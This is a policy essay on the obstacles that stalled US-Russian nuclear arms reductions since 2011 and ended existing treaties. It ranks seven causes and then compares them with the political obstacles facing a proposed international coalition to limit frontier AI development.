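Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era missiles and submarines, but the effort has had many failures. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. Western sanctions and the war in Ukraine have slowed the work. In 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's bombers, leaving about 60. Russia has had more success with unusual weapons that could evade American defences. In October 2025 it tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile that it claimed flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and it also claimed to have tested a nuclear-armed torpedo.

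In November 2024 Russia also appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus says his country hosts dozens of Russian warheads. Satellite images show new fences, guarded garages and air defences at a depot there, but no public evidence proves that the warheads have arrived.

The American stockpile has hardly changed in size. Replacing its weapons is taking longer and costing more than planned, and the current land-based missiles, due to retire in the mid-2030s, must now last until at least 2050. In Europe, the United States has replaced its older bombs with about 100 to 120 B61-12s, a new guided model that can destroy a target with a smaller explosion because it is more accurate.

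Britain reversed its policy of reductions in 2021, when it raised its stockpile limit from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped publishing how many it had deployed. It also plans to buy 12 American aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, which would give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. France plans to open another nuclear airbase by 2035, with two more squadrons, and will need more warheads for them. In July 2025 the two governments agreed for the first time that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. One reason was Russia's hostility, and another was doubt about whether Trump would defend Europe.

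Extended deterrence was meant partly to spare allies the need for their own nuclear weapons. Britain and France already had theirs, but they are now less sure that the United States would defend them, and they are enlarging their forces or preparing to do so.

### Matching two rivals at once

The United States wants China in the next treaty, but China refuses. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) gives China's reason as the gap between its estimated 620 warheads and the more than 5,000 each held by the United States and Russia. Even without the retired warheads included in those larger figures, the American stockpile is six times China's and the Russian one seven times. Equal limits would either allow China a huge increase or require the other two to make cuts they have never considered, while unequal limits would require China to accept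 permanent inferiority.

Leaving China out creates a different difficulty. Suppose that the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. As long as China has any warheads, no pair of American and Russian totals can satisfy both governments, because an American arsenal equal to the other two combined would be larger than Russia's.

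If each responds to the other in turn, the totals climb. With Russia starting at 1,550 and China staying at 600:

| Round | Russia has | China has | United States builds up to | Russia then builds up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 600 | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| 2 | 2,150 | 600 | 2,750 | 2,750 |
| 3 | 2,750 | 600 | 3,350 | 3,350 |

Each round adds 600 warheads to both sides, although China has added none. If Russia also insisted on matching Britain and France, which have 515 warheads between them, it would add another 515 each round.

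The example illustrates a logic and is not a forecast. It mixes deployed warheads with a Chinese stockpile that is mostly in storage, and it ignores limits on money and factories, which would soon matter. The United States has enough stored strategic warheads for about three rounds. Russia has enough for one, after which it would have to adapt other warheads or make new ones.

The spiral also depends on both governments seeking equality, which they don't have to do. In 2013, the Joint Chiefs accepted a force of about a thousand deployed warheads. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in June 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined. A government that wants only to be sure of retaliating can ignore much of a rival's buildup, as long as enough of its own weapons would survive an attack.

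American war plans have also traditionally called for limiting damage, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can land. Under such a plan, every new Chinese silo is another target, so the United States needs more warheads even if it does not seek parity. Supporters of a larger force argue that the United States may have to fight Russia and China at the same time or one after the other. Opponents expect that both countries would respond by building more weapons.

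In August 2026 the Pentagon previewed a review that may weaken this demand. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests this change could avert a strategic arms race with Russia and China. But the review also recommends more options for limited nuclear war, which probably means more short-range weapons. Some Republicans in Congress dislike giving up the pursuit of superiority, and the administration has not said whether it will enlarge its strategic force.

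The problem also extends beyond three countries to India and Pakistan. India is increasingly building longer-range missiles with China in mind while still planning for war with Pakistan, which is expected to keep expanding its own arsenal. When the two fought in May 2025, Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear missions. A limit acceptable to China would therefore have to take account of India, which has its own reasons to resist one.

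### The summit in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping received Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the three countries' first summit. They met for 80 minutes. The official text, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three deal with United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

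They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on limits. The declaration does not mention a successor to New START, a freeze on deployments, nuclear testing or missile defence. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had also agreed that guardrails for artificial intelligence were a good thing, but the declaration does not mention AI either.

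Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The five recognised nuclear powers repeated this on 3 January 2022, in a statement that went much further.

| | Five powers, January 2022 | Three powers, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cannot be won and must never be fought | The same words |
| Abolition | "Ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned |
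| The NPT's duty to negotiate disarmament | Reaffirmed | Not mentioned |
| Existing arms control agreements | To be preserved and complied with | Not mentioned |
| Next step | Continue diplomatic efforts to avoid military confrontation | A dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation |

The comparison shows how far the official aim had shrunk in under five years, though stronger words might not have achieved more. Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight weeks after signing the 2022 statement and suspended New START a year later. The five powers have also held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010, but Kimball says in the Arms Control Association's journal that these have produced no tangible results on disarmament. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers while they negotiate. A freeze would suit the United States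 and Russia better than China, which would have to keep a far smaller arsenal than theirs.

The one possible sign of movement came in remarks published before the meeting, in which Xi repeated that nuclear weapons should eventually be destroyed but left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The omission may mean little. The same morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China. He said a country needed only about ten, but that such a reduction was "a hard thing" for him to do.

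In June Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he had seen signs of American interest in strategic stability talks but wanted the United States to change its policy towards Russia first, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday". Russia lowered expectations the day after the summit. Ryabkov said the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

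## Which obstacles stopped progress

Progress stopped twice. Between February 2011, when New START took effect, and June 2013, when Russia rejected Obama's offer in Berlin, it became clear that no second treaty would follow. Then, between 2019 and 2026, the existing limits ended too. The two failures may have different causes, because governments often keep an old agreement long after they lose interest in making a new one. Russia and the United States, for example, kept inspecting each other's bases for almost seven years after the Berlin offer.

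Officials, campaigners and scholars have blamed at least seven obstacles, and three tests help to compare them. An obstacle that stopped progress should have existed before progress stopped. If cuts went ahead while it existed, it can't have been enough to stop them on its own, unless it grew later. If it was decisive, removing it alone should have brought further cuts. This last test involves guessing about events that never happened.

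An American president could cut the nuclear arsenal through an agreement with Russia or by retiring weapons without waiting for Moscow, as both Presidents Bush had done. Some obstacles blocked only one of these routes.

### The two-thirds rule in the Senate

The Constitution has always required a two-thirds Senate vote to approve treaties, and the Senate still approved treaties with Russia in 2003 and 2010. But as the parties grew more polarized, opponents could demand more in return for their consent, as they did over New START.

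If the Senate had needed only a simple majority to end debate and approve a treaty, its 53 Democrats and independents in January 2011 could have approved the CTBT without any Republican votes. That would have kept one of Obama's pledges but removed no warheads. Russia refused to cut warheads before there was any text for the Senate to vote on. Roberts describes the American offer as a reciprocal move to 1,000 warheads under New START itself. The treaty set maximums, so both countries could have gone below them without a new vote, but Russia still wasn't interested.

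The Senate's two-thirds rule for approving treaties did more damage by restricting what Obama could offer Russia. Republican senators would not consider limits on missile defence, which were Russia's most consistent demand. Without the rule, Obama might have proposed such limits, though he also wanted defences against Iran and North Korea.

Congress also resisted cuts that needed no treaty, but less consistently. It apparently objected less when the cuts came with new weapons. Kristensen, in *US Nuclear Stockpile Numbers Published Enroute To Hiroshima*, points out that the modernisation plan Congress approved included unilateral cuts. It would halve the number of nuclear bombs for aircraft, put 48 fewer missiles on submarines than planned under New START, and retire surplus submarine warheads in the late 2020s.

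A president's party also mattered. By Doyle's figures, the elder Bush cut the stockpile by 9,497 warheads and his son by 5,304, while Clinton cut it by 3,182. Obama's cuts totaled 1,255 by the end of his presidency. Kristensen told The World (2016) that the administrations that talk most about reducing nuclear weapons "tend to reduce the least". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the younger Bush's cuts partly to the large surplus he inherited and partly to the lack of opposition in Congress, which it regards as a privilege of Republican presidents. Four presidents are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits the argument by Kreps and her colleagues that arms control is politically harder for doves.

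### A president, retired statesmen and private foundations

According to an article by Joseph Cirincione in Common Dreams (2016), 88% of living former secretaries of state supported nuclear abolition, along with 70% of former national security advisers and 62% of former secretaries of defense. But none of these former officials had a vote in the Senate. Polls found public support for abolition, but there is little sign that many Americans based their votes on it.

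Modernisation had firmer political support than abolition. A senator from Tennessee who voted for modernisation could point to a new uranium plant and its jobs, while the benefits of abolition would be spread across the world and might take decades to arrive.

Roberts found that the administration's mixture of disarmament and deterrence had no natural constituency, and people who supported it privately usually took a more one-sided position in public. There were also few new ideas. Most proposals still came from the 2007 article by Shultz and his colleagues, and when those met resistance, experts mainly advised the government to try harder. Since the Cold War, the United States had closed several offices that used to do such thinking, including the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

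Outside government, Roberts adds, universities lost interest, and many foundations moved their money elsewhere or funded only narrow parts of the subject. Campaign groups then put more effort into advocacy and less into analysis. He gives no amounts or dates, so it is hard to tell whether foundations shifted their funding before the policy stalled or because it had stalled. Even basic factual research depended on such grants. For example, the New Land Foundation and the Ploughshares Fund supported Kristensen's 2016 analysis of the stockpile. Critics of the movement also had private backers, including the Sarah Scaife Foundation, which paid for Ford's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), a sceptical history of disarmament campaigns.

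The base of support was already this narrow in 2009 and 2010, when Obama achieved most of what he did, and the Republican presidents who cut the arsenal most had no abolition movement behind them. But the narrow base left the policy dependent on Obama's attention. Cirincione thinks that Obama stopped pushing in 2011, except on Iran, and that the weapons programmes then went ahead without his guidance. Pomper (2016), in *Why Obama’s Nuclear Nonproliferation Commitments Fell Short*, calls the presidency an object lesson in how little one president can shape the global nuclear order against rivals, allies, Congress and his own departments.

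A mass movement would probably have changed American policy more than Russian policy. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state under Trump, argues that protest weakens democracies because dictators can ignore it. His best example is the neutron bomb, which President Carter cancelled after a public campaign that Soviet intelligence had encouraged. The argument is weaker against a campaign for a verified treaty that would bind both sides, but Putin would still have had to sign it. With more public pressure, Obama might have won a few more votes for the test ban or bought fewer new weapons, but he would probably not have got a second treaty.

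### Laboratories, armed services and allies

The weapons laboratories, the armed services and the allies under American protection all had reasons to resist cuts. They had the same reasons in 1991, when George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons, so their resistance can't have been enough on its own to stop progress.

The military also resisted less than one might expect. According to Kristensen, US Strategic Command, which would fight a nuclear war, recommended about 300 land-based missiles when Obama took office, fewer than the 400 planned under New START. In 2012 the Pentagon concluded that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage even by cheating or breaking out of the treaty, mainly because some American submarines are always at sea. The armed services seem to have cared more about replacing their weapons than about how many they had, since a service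 that gives up a whole type of weapon loses a mission and the budget and careers that go with it.

Officials sometimes compromise because they expect opposition, before anyone has opposed them. Egeland (2021), in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, gives the example of Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, who asked Congress for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he expected to lose credibility if he asked for fewer. Each such request makes a smaller one look more extreme the next year.

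Allies probably had more influence than the generals. Obama's officials had committed to maintain and "strengthen" extended deterrence, and they judged every proposed step by that standard. According to Roberts, a significant number of allies thought the United States had already gone far enough, and a few thought it had gone too far. But in 2009 Germany's coalition government promised to work for the removal of American bombs from German soil. It backed down after three former British and American officials replied that Germany wanted "others to risk nuclear retaliation on its behalf".

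If the allies had not worried about a smaller arsenal, Obama could have made the one-third cut without Russia, since the Joint Chiefs had accepted it. That would have taken about 520 warheads out of deployment, though probably only into storage, where a later president could have retrieved them. By the last test, then, allied anxiety was a strong obstacle to unilateral cuts but a weak one to a treaty, because Russia would still have refused.

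### Russian fear of American strength

Russia worried about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons well before 2011, but it still signed START in 1991, while the Strategic Defense Initiative was running, and another treaty in 2002, the year the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These treaties are only weak evidence against the view that such worries stopped further cuts. Missile defence becomes more threatening as arsenals shrink, so earlier progress made this obstacle larger. Russia could accept the earlier limits and still refuse to go down to 1,000 warheads.

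The most telling evidence that missile defence was an obstacle comes from Roberts, who has no reason to exaggerate the problem because he defends the administration and mainly blames Putin. He writes that without some sign that the United States would address their concerns about it, the Russians "were simply uninterested in arms control discussions".

He doubts that a concession would have been enough. He thinks Putin valued the weapons as part of Russia's identity as well as for intimidation. At a 2007 press conference, Putin said that Russia's traditional faiths and its nuclear shield both strengthened Russian statehood. A leader who thinks this way may not give up much for a limit on interceptors. But Putin was still Russia's most powerful politician when it signed New START three years later, so such beliefs did not rule out a modest treaty.

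Kristensen estimated in 2016 that Russia had reduced its stockpile by more than 1,000 warheads during Obama's presidency. The Russian government was evidently willing to have fewer weapons but refused to promise to keep the number low. A government that doesn't know what defences it will face in ten years has good reason to avoid such a promise. But some of those warheads were probably old and due for retirement anyway, so the estimate doesn't show what Putin was thinking.

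### States outside the talks

The absence of Britain, France and China probably did not stop the second treaty, although Russian officials cited it as a reason to refuse. Washington and Moscow had reached all their agreements from 1972 to 2010 without those countries, whose arsenals were still small in 2013. If all three had offered to freeze their forces that summer, Russia would still have had its other objections, about missile defence and conventional weapons.

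China became much more important later, as its arsenal more than doubled. Both Washington and Moscow resented the INF Treaty for leaving other states free to build the missiles it banned, and Trump wanted any successor to New START to include China. In 2019 Roberts thought the three largest powers were reacting to one another, each trying to avoid falling behind rather than to gain superiority. If he was right, arsenals can grow even when nobody wants an arms race, and reassurances about intentions will not be enough to stop that growth.

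### War and broken treaties

The annexation of Crimea and the American accusation over the INF Treaty both came the year after Russia turned down the Berlin offer, so neither can explain the refusal. An earlier war had not prevented progress. Russian troops fought in Georgia in August 2008, but according to Doyle, the United States and Russia announced a "reset" the following March. They signed New START 20 months after the war. If Russia had not annexed Crimea, the Berlin offer would still have failed, but the two governments would have had a better chance of returning to it.

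Russia helped undo existing limits on nuclear weapons. Its violation of the INF Treaty gave the United States the main reason to leave, and it suspended New START a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. New START had survived eight years of lesser conflict over Ukraine, so it took a much larger war for Russia to suspend it.

Ford argues more broadly that arms reductions became possible because Cold War tensions were fading, and that the reductions did not themselves end the Cold War. The huge cuts of the early 1990s support him. The INF Treaty fits less well, since Reagan and Gorbachev signed it in 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell, and it may have helped reduce tensions. Ford's argument still has some merit. The United States has never worried about British missiles, which could destroy American cities as surely as Chinese ones, because it does not expect Britain to fire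 them. Russia likewise fears American interceptors partly because it fears the United States. But nobody knows how to negotiate an end to a rivalry, while two governments can negotiate limits on interceptors within a few years.

### No plan for the last warhead

Countries have never agreed on a plan for verifying and enforcing abolition. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled the technology for making bombs. The Soviet Union, already working on its own bomb, rejected it. Washington and Moscow later made all their cuts without such a plan, and going from 1,550 warheads to 1,000 would have needed little more verification than New START already provided. The lack of a plan is therefore not why the cuts stopped, but it is unclear whether they could ever have led to abolition without one.

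Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought that supporters of abolition had not faced this question. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, or at the bottom of a well, where the water would hide its radiation. He thought that only an informer was likely to expose it, and that a responsible government would keep some material in reserve and have to assume that others did too.

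Even a government that disarmed honestly would have its scientists and laboratories. Schelling thought the useful question was how many weapons a country could build and how soon. Suppose two rivals have disarmed, and one could rebuild a bomb in three weeks and the other in five. If both start on the same day, the faster one will be the only nuclear power for two weeks. If the slower one secretly starts three weeks early, it will be the only nuclear power for a week. Schelling wrote that this "would be a nervous world", because in a crisis each rival would have a reason to start first, and whichever finished first could bomb the other's laboratories or demand its surrender.

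This is the best case against zero, but it depends on comparing that nervous world with the "nuclear quiet" of 2009, when Schelling saw no sign of an arms race among the existing nuclear powers. That quiet has ended, so the choice now looks more like one between two nervous worlds. Schelling also suggested that disarmed states might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament immediately. The writer Jonathan Schell had explored a similar idea, "weaponless deterrence", in 1984, and even Ford considers it thoughtful. This kind of deterrence would work better if rebuilding took years instead of weeks, because inspectors would have time to notice and other states time to respond.

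Enforcement may be harder than detection. Roberts thinks a disarmed world would need a Security Council that could act quickly against a cheat, by force if necessary, and that the veto would have to be restricted. The five countries that now have a veto all have nuclear weapons, so any of them could cheat on disarmament and then block its own punishment. Roberts notes that the Council could not respond effectively even when Syria, a much weaker state, violated the ban on chemical weapons.

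None of these objections to zero was an argument for keeping 1,550 warheads. Schelling thought drastic reductions made sense, as Brown and Deutch had in 2007. Sceptics about zero could have supported the Berlin offer, so their doubts do not explain why it failed.

### Whether conditions or willpower were missing

Roberts attributes the entire lack of progress to unmet conditions. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review had listed them: settled regional disputes, an end to proliferation, much more openness, reliable ways to detect cheating, and enforcement strong enough to deter it. Most were further from being met in 2016 than in 2009. As evidence, he can cite the number of governments that declined to help, from Russia and China to many American allies. He adds that there is no evidence that American restraint pressures leaders in Moscow or Beijing to do the same.

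But the review listed conditions for giving up nuclear weapons altogether, whereas Obama proposed to keep about 1,000 deployed, a level the Pentagon had already found safe. The United States could also have helped meet some of the conditions itself, for example by ratifying the test ban. Many governments reject attaching any conditions to disarmament. South Africa's ambassador said at an NPT meeting in 2018 that Article VI "contains no such conditions".

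Arms control advocates think Obama wasted an opportunity. Cirincione accepts that Russia refused and Republicans obstructed, but he calls the worst failures self-inflicted. In *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*, Kristensen reported that the administration had quietly retired nearly 500 warheads without a treaty requiring it. The final total was larger than the arsenals of the seven smaller nuclear powers combined, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Obama could clearly make cuts without Russia when he wanted to. In May 2016, Kristensen listed further steps Obama could take before leaving office, such as cancelling the new air-launched cruise missile and reducing land-based missiles to about 300.

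Roberts replies that the president and his closest advisers saw little practical value in many such proposals, because these would not have eased tensions enough for other countries to follow. Several steps on Kristensen's list would also have only brought forward cuts already planned for the 2020s and 2030s. The advocates are right that Obama could have retired several hundred more warheads and bought fewer new ones, but it is much less likely that doing so would have changed Russia's answer.

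### A goal that is always in the future

Egeland's explanation is more radical. He argues that since the 1960s governments and experts have shared an ideology of "nuclear order", a set of assumptions that guide what people think is possible. Under this ideology, abolition is a noble but distant goal, and deterrence is legitimate until it is reached. Some danger always makes disarmament seem premature, so the goal never comes closer and mainly serves to make an unequal arrangement look temporary.

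On this reading, Shultz, Kissinger, Perry and Nunn changed very little. They promised to work towards abolition as a distant goal, and in the meantime they recommended protecting the deterrent and taking steps that diplomats had been proposing for decades. Egeland observes that after more than fifty years none of the main steps was complete, including the test ban, an end to producing bomb material and a general promise of no first use. He also counted 728 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019 that mentioned nuclear weapons. Just over two thirds concerned Iran or North Korea, and only 30 mentioned modernisation or arms racing by the established nuclear powers.

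Roberts disagrees with Egeland about almost everything, but his case for keeping the goal of abolition unintentionally supports Egeland on one point. Roberts recommends keeping the goal because the NPT depends on it and because democratic publics will not accept nuclear danger forever, and he adds that there is no need to settle now whether abolition is feasible. These are reasons to profess the goal whether or not anyone can reach it.

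Egeland's theory has more trouble explaining the timing. If the same ideology has prevailed since the 1960s, it can't by itself explain why arsenals shrank quickly in the 1990s and slowly after 2010. Egeland (2020) answers in *Who stole disarmament?* that governments weren't moving towards abolition even in the 1990s, because they were already keeping nuclear weapons as a hedge against an uncertain future. That may be true of their intentions, but arsenals still shrank by tens of thousands of warheads. Naomi Egel, reviewing Egeland's later book, likewise warns that his emphasis on whether other states are recognised as equals can lead to undervaluing cuts that the nuclear powers negotiated among themselves.

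Events have also not matched the cycle Egeland described, in which the NPT's members reach agreement at every other review conference because they fear the treaty will collapse. After the 2015 conference failed, the next was due to succeed, though he was unsure how the ban treaty would affect this. It failed in 2022, and so did the one after it. The nuclear powers now seem less worried about keeping up appearances than his theory implies.

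His account is most useful for explaining why so many governments endorsed abolition for so long without planning for it, which the other explanations leave open. It explains the lack of a deadline or an enforcement scheme better than it explains Russia's refusal in 2013.

### Ranking the seven

No single obstacle passes all three tests, which is what one would expect if a new treaty needed several kinds of consent at once. Suppose it needed Russia's agreement, the Senate's approval and a president willing to spend years on it, with a 40% chance of getting each. If those chances were independent, the treaty would have about a 6% chance. Making any one of the three certain would raise that only to 16%.

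In reality, the chances of Russian and Senate consent were linked, because a binding limit on missile defence would have raised the first and lowered the second. Obama had no offer that was likely to satisfy both, which is the best short explanation for why there was no second treaty. Russian fear and the Senate rule therefore rank together as the top obstacles.

| Obstacle | Rank in stopping further cuts, 2011–2016 | Part in ending existing limits, 2019–2026 |
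|---|---|---|
| Russian fear of American missile defence and conventional strength | 1 | Moderate |
| The Senate's two-thirds rule | 2 | Small |
| Resistance from laboratories, armed services and allies | 3 | Small |
| Dependence on one president and a small elite | 4 | Large |
| States outside the talks | 5 | Large |
| War and treaty violations | 6 | Largest |
| No agreed plan for verifying and enforcing zero | 7 | None |

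Dependence on one president did more harm in the second period because treaties are easier to leave than to join. Trump left the INF Treaty and let New START expire without asking the Senate. The 2010 bargain had secured New START's ratification, but it could not bind a later president who disliked the treaty.

The bottom two places are fairly secure. War and treaty violations came too late to stop the second treaty, and the lack of a plan for reaching zero weapons had never prevented a cut. The order of the middle three could easily change depending on how much weight one gives to unilateral cuts. If those were all that counted, allied anxiety and opposition in Congress would come first, and Russian fear would matter only because Obama chose to make his cuts conditional on Russia's.

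Russian fear was probably the main obstacle, with perhaps 60% confidence. The main reason for doubt is that the United States never offered a binding limit on missile defence, which would have tested whether the fear was real. If Putin would have refused such an offer, his complaints were mostly a pretext, and the real obstacle was that he valued a large arsenal for status and intimidation. No American concession on interceptors would have changed that. Russian government records might settle the matter, but historians are unlikely to see them soon.

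## Which of these obstacles a coalition to restrain AI would face

In early December 2026, no treaty limited the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. American companies had made voluntary safety promises, and the American and Chinese governments had started to talk. An AI restraint coalition, in which states and perhaps companies agree to slow or limit that development, would have to go much further.

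### What governments and companies have agreed

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards.

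The pledges had no dates until 3 December. By the end of that month, each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that nobody has said when the auditors must finish. None of the pledges limits how capable a model may be or how much computing power a company may use to train it.

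Anthropic has slowed part of its own work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September and announced a delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident prompted the decision.

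The delay probably makes little difference to the overall pace, because Anthropic's research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop the next one. Lifland expects that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

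Talks between Washington and Beijing are at an earlier stage. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After the Shenzhen summit, where Trump said he and Xi thought AI guardrails were a good thing, Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work.

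### One proposed treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its executive council. The treaty would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model.

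| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | No restriction |

The ban would start well below the current frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted number of operations. People could keep using existing models. Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Members would also ban research into more efficient training methods, since developers could otherwise get better models from the same chips. The coalition would refuse to sell chips to states outside it. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means.

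The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, cost investors money and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also say there is no political will for it yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

The proposed halt resembles nuclear abolition more than arms control. New START could tolerate a little cheating, but a single successful violation might defeat the purpose of a halt. A coalition that only wanted to slow development could tolerate more violations, so cheating would be a more manageable obstacle for it.

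### What senators might ask for

A treaty with China would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, as New START did. The Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, but the Democrats would still need Republican votes to approve a treaty. The Democrats also might not support one that Trump had negotiated. Their leader in the Senate, Charles Schumer, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment", Reuters reported.

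Trump might have one advantage over Obama, if Kreps and her colleagues are right that hawkish presidents have to concede less to get arms control treaties ratified. If Trump wanted limits on AI, he could probably win over some Republicans who would refuse the same text from a Democrat. So far he has shown little interest in limits, and on the day the companies signed the accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology.

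No AI treaty exists yet, but the New START debate suggests what senators might demand in return for ratifying one. In that debate, they demanded money for the weapons the treaty did not cut. For AI, the obvious equivalents are money for military AI and tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Tighter chip controls would cause the same trouble as missile defence did, when Republican senators refused the limits that Russia wanted. China wants American chips, and many in Washington see withholding them as the main way to stay ahead. Even Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". A president might again struggle to get the Senate to accept the concession that the rival most wants.

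An AI treaty would need the same two-thirds vote in the Senate as a nuclear treaty, but the United States has more ways to act without a treaty on AI than it had on warheads. Many of the leading developers are American companies, and Congress could limit them by ordinary law. That takes 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers. A president could also make an agreement with China without the Senate's approval, though the next president could drop it, as Trump dropped the 2015 agreement with Iran.

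### Public support and one president

Support for abolition was wide but shallow, and the policy depended heavily on Obama himself. Restraining AI also has public supporters. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reported that by September 2026 prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation.

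Signatures and public appeals reveal little about whether people will vote based on an issue, which is what matters. Global Zero's poll found large majorities for eliminating nuclear weapons in 2008, but few senators worried about it. The Republican defeat in the 2026 midterms does not by itself show that many people voted based on AI.

Even so, a coalition to restrain AI could have a natural constituency, which Roberts found that Obama's nuclear policy lacked. Scher and colleagues think people might support a halt to AI because they fear mass unemployment or misuse, even if they do not expect AI to escape human control. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI have an immediate reason to want it slowed. A politician could address that worry more easily by other means, such as higher unemployment benefits, but a coalition can use allies who join it for other reasons.

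Such support may not last. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) examines the Baruch Plan and the debate around it from 1944 to 1951. It finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people face a technology that threatens their existence, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical. Some officials backed control of the bomb because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. An American official today could likewise propose a halt that China was bound to reject, then blame China for the race.

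A coalition to restrain AI would still depend heavily on one president. The September accord was Trump's project, the companies can leave it without penalty, and his successor could ignore it. But this obstacle is probably weaker than it was for abolition, because voters who fear for their jobs would give a later president more reason to return to restraining AI than Obama's successors had to return to abolition.

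### Companies, investors and the armed forces

The weapons laboratories could accept fewer warheads in exchange for new buildings, and the armed services could accept fewer in exchange for new missiles. AI companies would be much harder to compensate for a limit on AI. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors pay such prices largely because they expect far better models than today's. If a treaty banned those models, the companies would lose much of what they are selling to investors, and a concession like the new uranium plant in Tennessee would not make up for that loss.

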